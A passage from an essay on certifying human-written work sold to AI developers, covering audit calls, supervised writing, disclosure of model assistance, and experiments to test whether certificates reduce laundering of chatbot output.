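A short conversation is harder to fake. The auditor could call a few workers without notice, ask why they chose their method and have them solve a variation of the problem on camera. If a call costs $30 for both people's time and the auditor checks one item in twenty, the average cost is $1.50 an item. But an expert who could have written the answer and used a chatbot to save time might still pass. For expensive work, a vendor could have some contractors write in a supervised room, where cheating is much harder,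 and compare that work with what they submit from home.

A certifier must also decide how much help from a model is acceptable. The nurse in Lahore would fail a strict test of human writing, because a model translated her answer. The certificate could instead list the tools she used and what she used them for. That would be more useful to the developer than a single "human" label, and the nurse would have no reason to hide the translation.

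### Evidence that a scheme works

If certified answers sold for much more than similar uncertified ones, honest sellers would have a reason to get certified. But the higher price would show only that buyers trusted the certificate, not that the answers were genuine. Buyers can misplace their trust for years, as Op4G's clients did.

A developer could run a better test by paying 50 experienced contractors to get model output certified by any method they liked, and recording the time and money that each success took. If many of them managed it for under $50 an item, the scheme would fail at the prices in the example. The contractors should be free to share methods, since people who cheat in the real market do so.

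The developer should also submit work that people wrote under supervision and count how much of it the certifier rejects. Suppose the certifier wrongly rejects 10% of honest items, which then sell for $10. An honest seller would receive an average of $55 an item instead of $60, and could afford to pay at most $16 for certification instead of $21. A certifier strict enough to keep cheats out might therefore also drive away honest sellers.

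A developer could test whether certificates reduce laundering by requiring them on a randomly chosen half of its projects and having an independent auditor estimate the share of model output in both halves. It should recruit the contractors before telling them which rules apply and count those who then leave, because a certificate that only moves cheats to other projects doesn't reduce laundering overall. The auditor shouldn't know which projects required certificates, and the certifier shouldn't pay for the audit. No such test seems to have been published for any of these schemes.
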